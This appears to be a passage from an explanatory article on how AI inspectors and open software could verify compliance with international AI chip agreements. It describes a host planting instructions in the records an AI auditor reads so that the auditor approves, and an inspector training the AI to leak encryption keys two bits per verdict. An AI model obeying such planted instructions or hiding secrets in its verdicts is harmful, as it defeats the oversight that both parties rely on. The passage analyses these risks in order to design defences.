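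The second run is harder to inspect. Cankaya's program uses a 4-gigabyte table to imitate a single function of an Nvidia chip, and that table is about a million times the size of the whole IBX II program. Nobody could read through it, but outsiders could test it by running a public model on both the program and the real chip and comparing the results bit by bit. The American laboratories used their open mode for much the same purpose.

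Neither approach can show whether a use was permitted. A vaccine researcher and a weapon maker might ask a model exactly the same question. Cankaya expects software, including AI, to make many of these judgements. He cites an inspector, built by Hausenloy and Li from Anthropic's Claude model, that used readings such as power and temperature to work out whether chips were training or running a model. In another design, Agentic Witnessing, an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

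Publishing such an AI would not let both sides check it the way they can check IBX II. They could have all its weights and still not know how it would judge a new record. The host also writes some of the text that the AI reads, and could insert instructions to approve it. Cankaya wants AI inspectors to resist this well enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, which is a lower standard than resisting every attempt.

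The host may also worry that the AI's verdicts could leak its secrets. An inspector might train the AI to choose some answers according to those secrets instead of the rules. Each verdict has four possible answers and can carry two bits, so 300 verdicts could carry 600 bits, more than enough for two encryption keys. If all three sets of computers ran that AI, they would give the same answers and the cross-check would not detect the leak. If they ran different AIs, they would often disagree about difficult cases. Releasing a single pass or fail for the whole day's sample would reduce the possible leak to one bit, but the inspector would not learn which record had failed.

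Open design also causes problems here. Harack and colleagues want the testing system to be open but some of the tests to stay secret, so that the host cannot prepare for them. With a warhead device, both sides can know the rule in advance, because knowing it does not change whether an object is a real warhead or a decoy. Baker and colleagues add that a model can pass every agreed test and still be dangerous if the negotiators chose the wrong tests.

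When the software cannot settle a case, Harack and colleagues would consider letting people look at the data. Because a person's memory can't be wiped like a computer's, the assessors might in extreme cases have to live and work in isolation for years. They would report only whether the host had complied, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides could see from outside the building.
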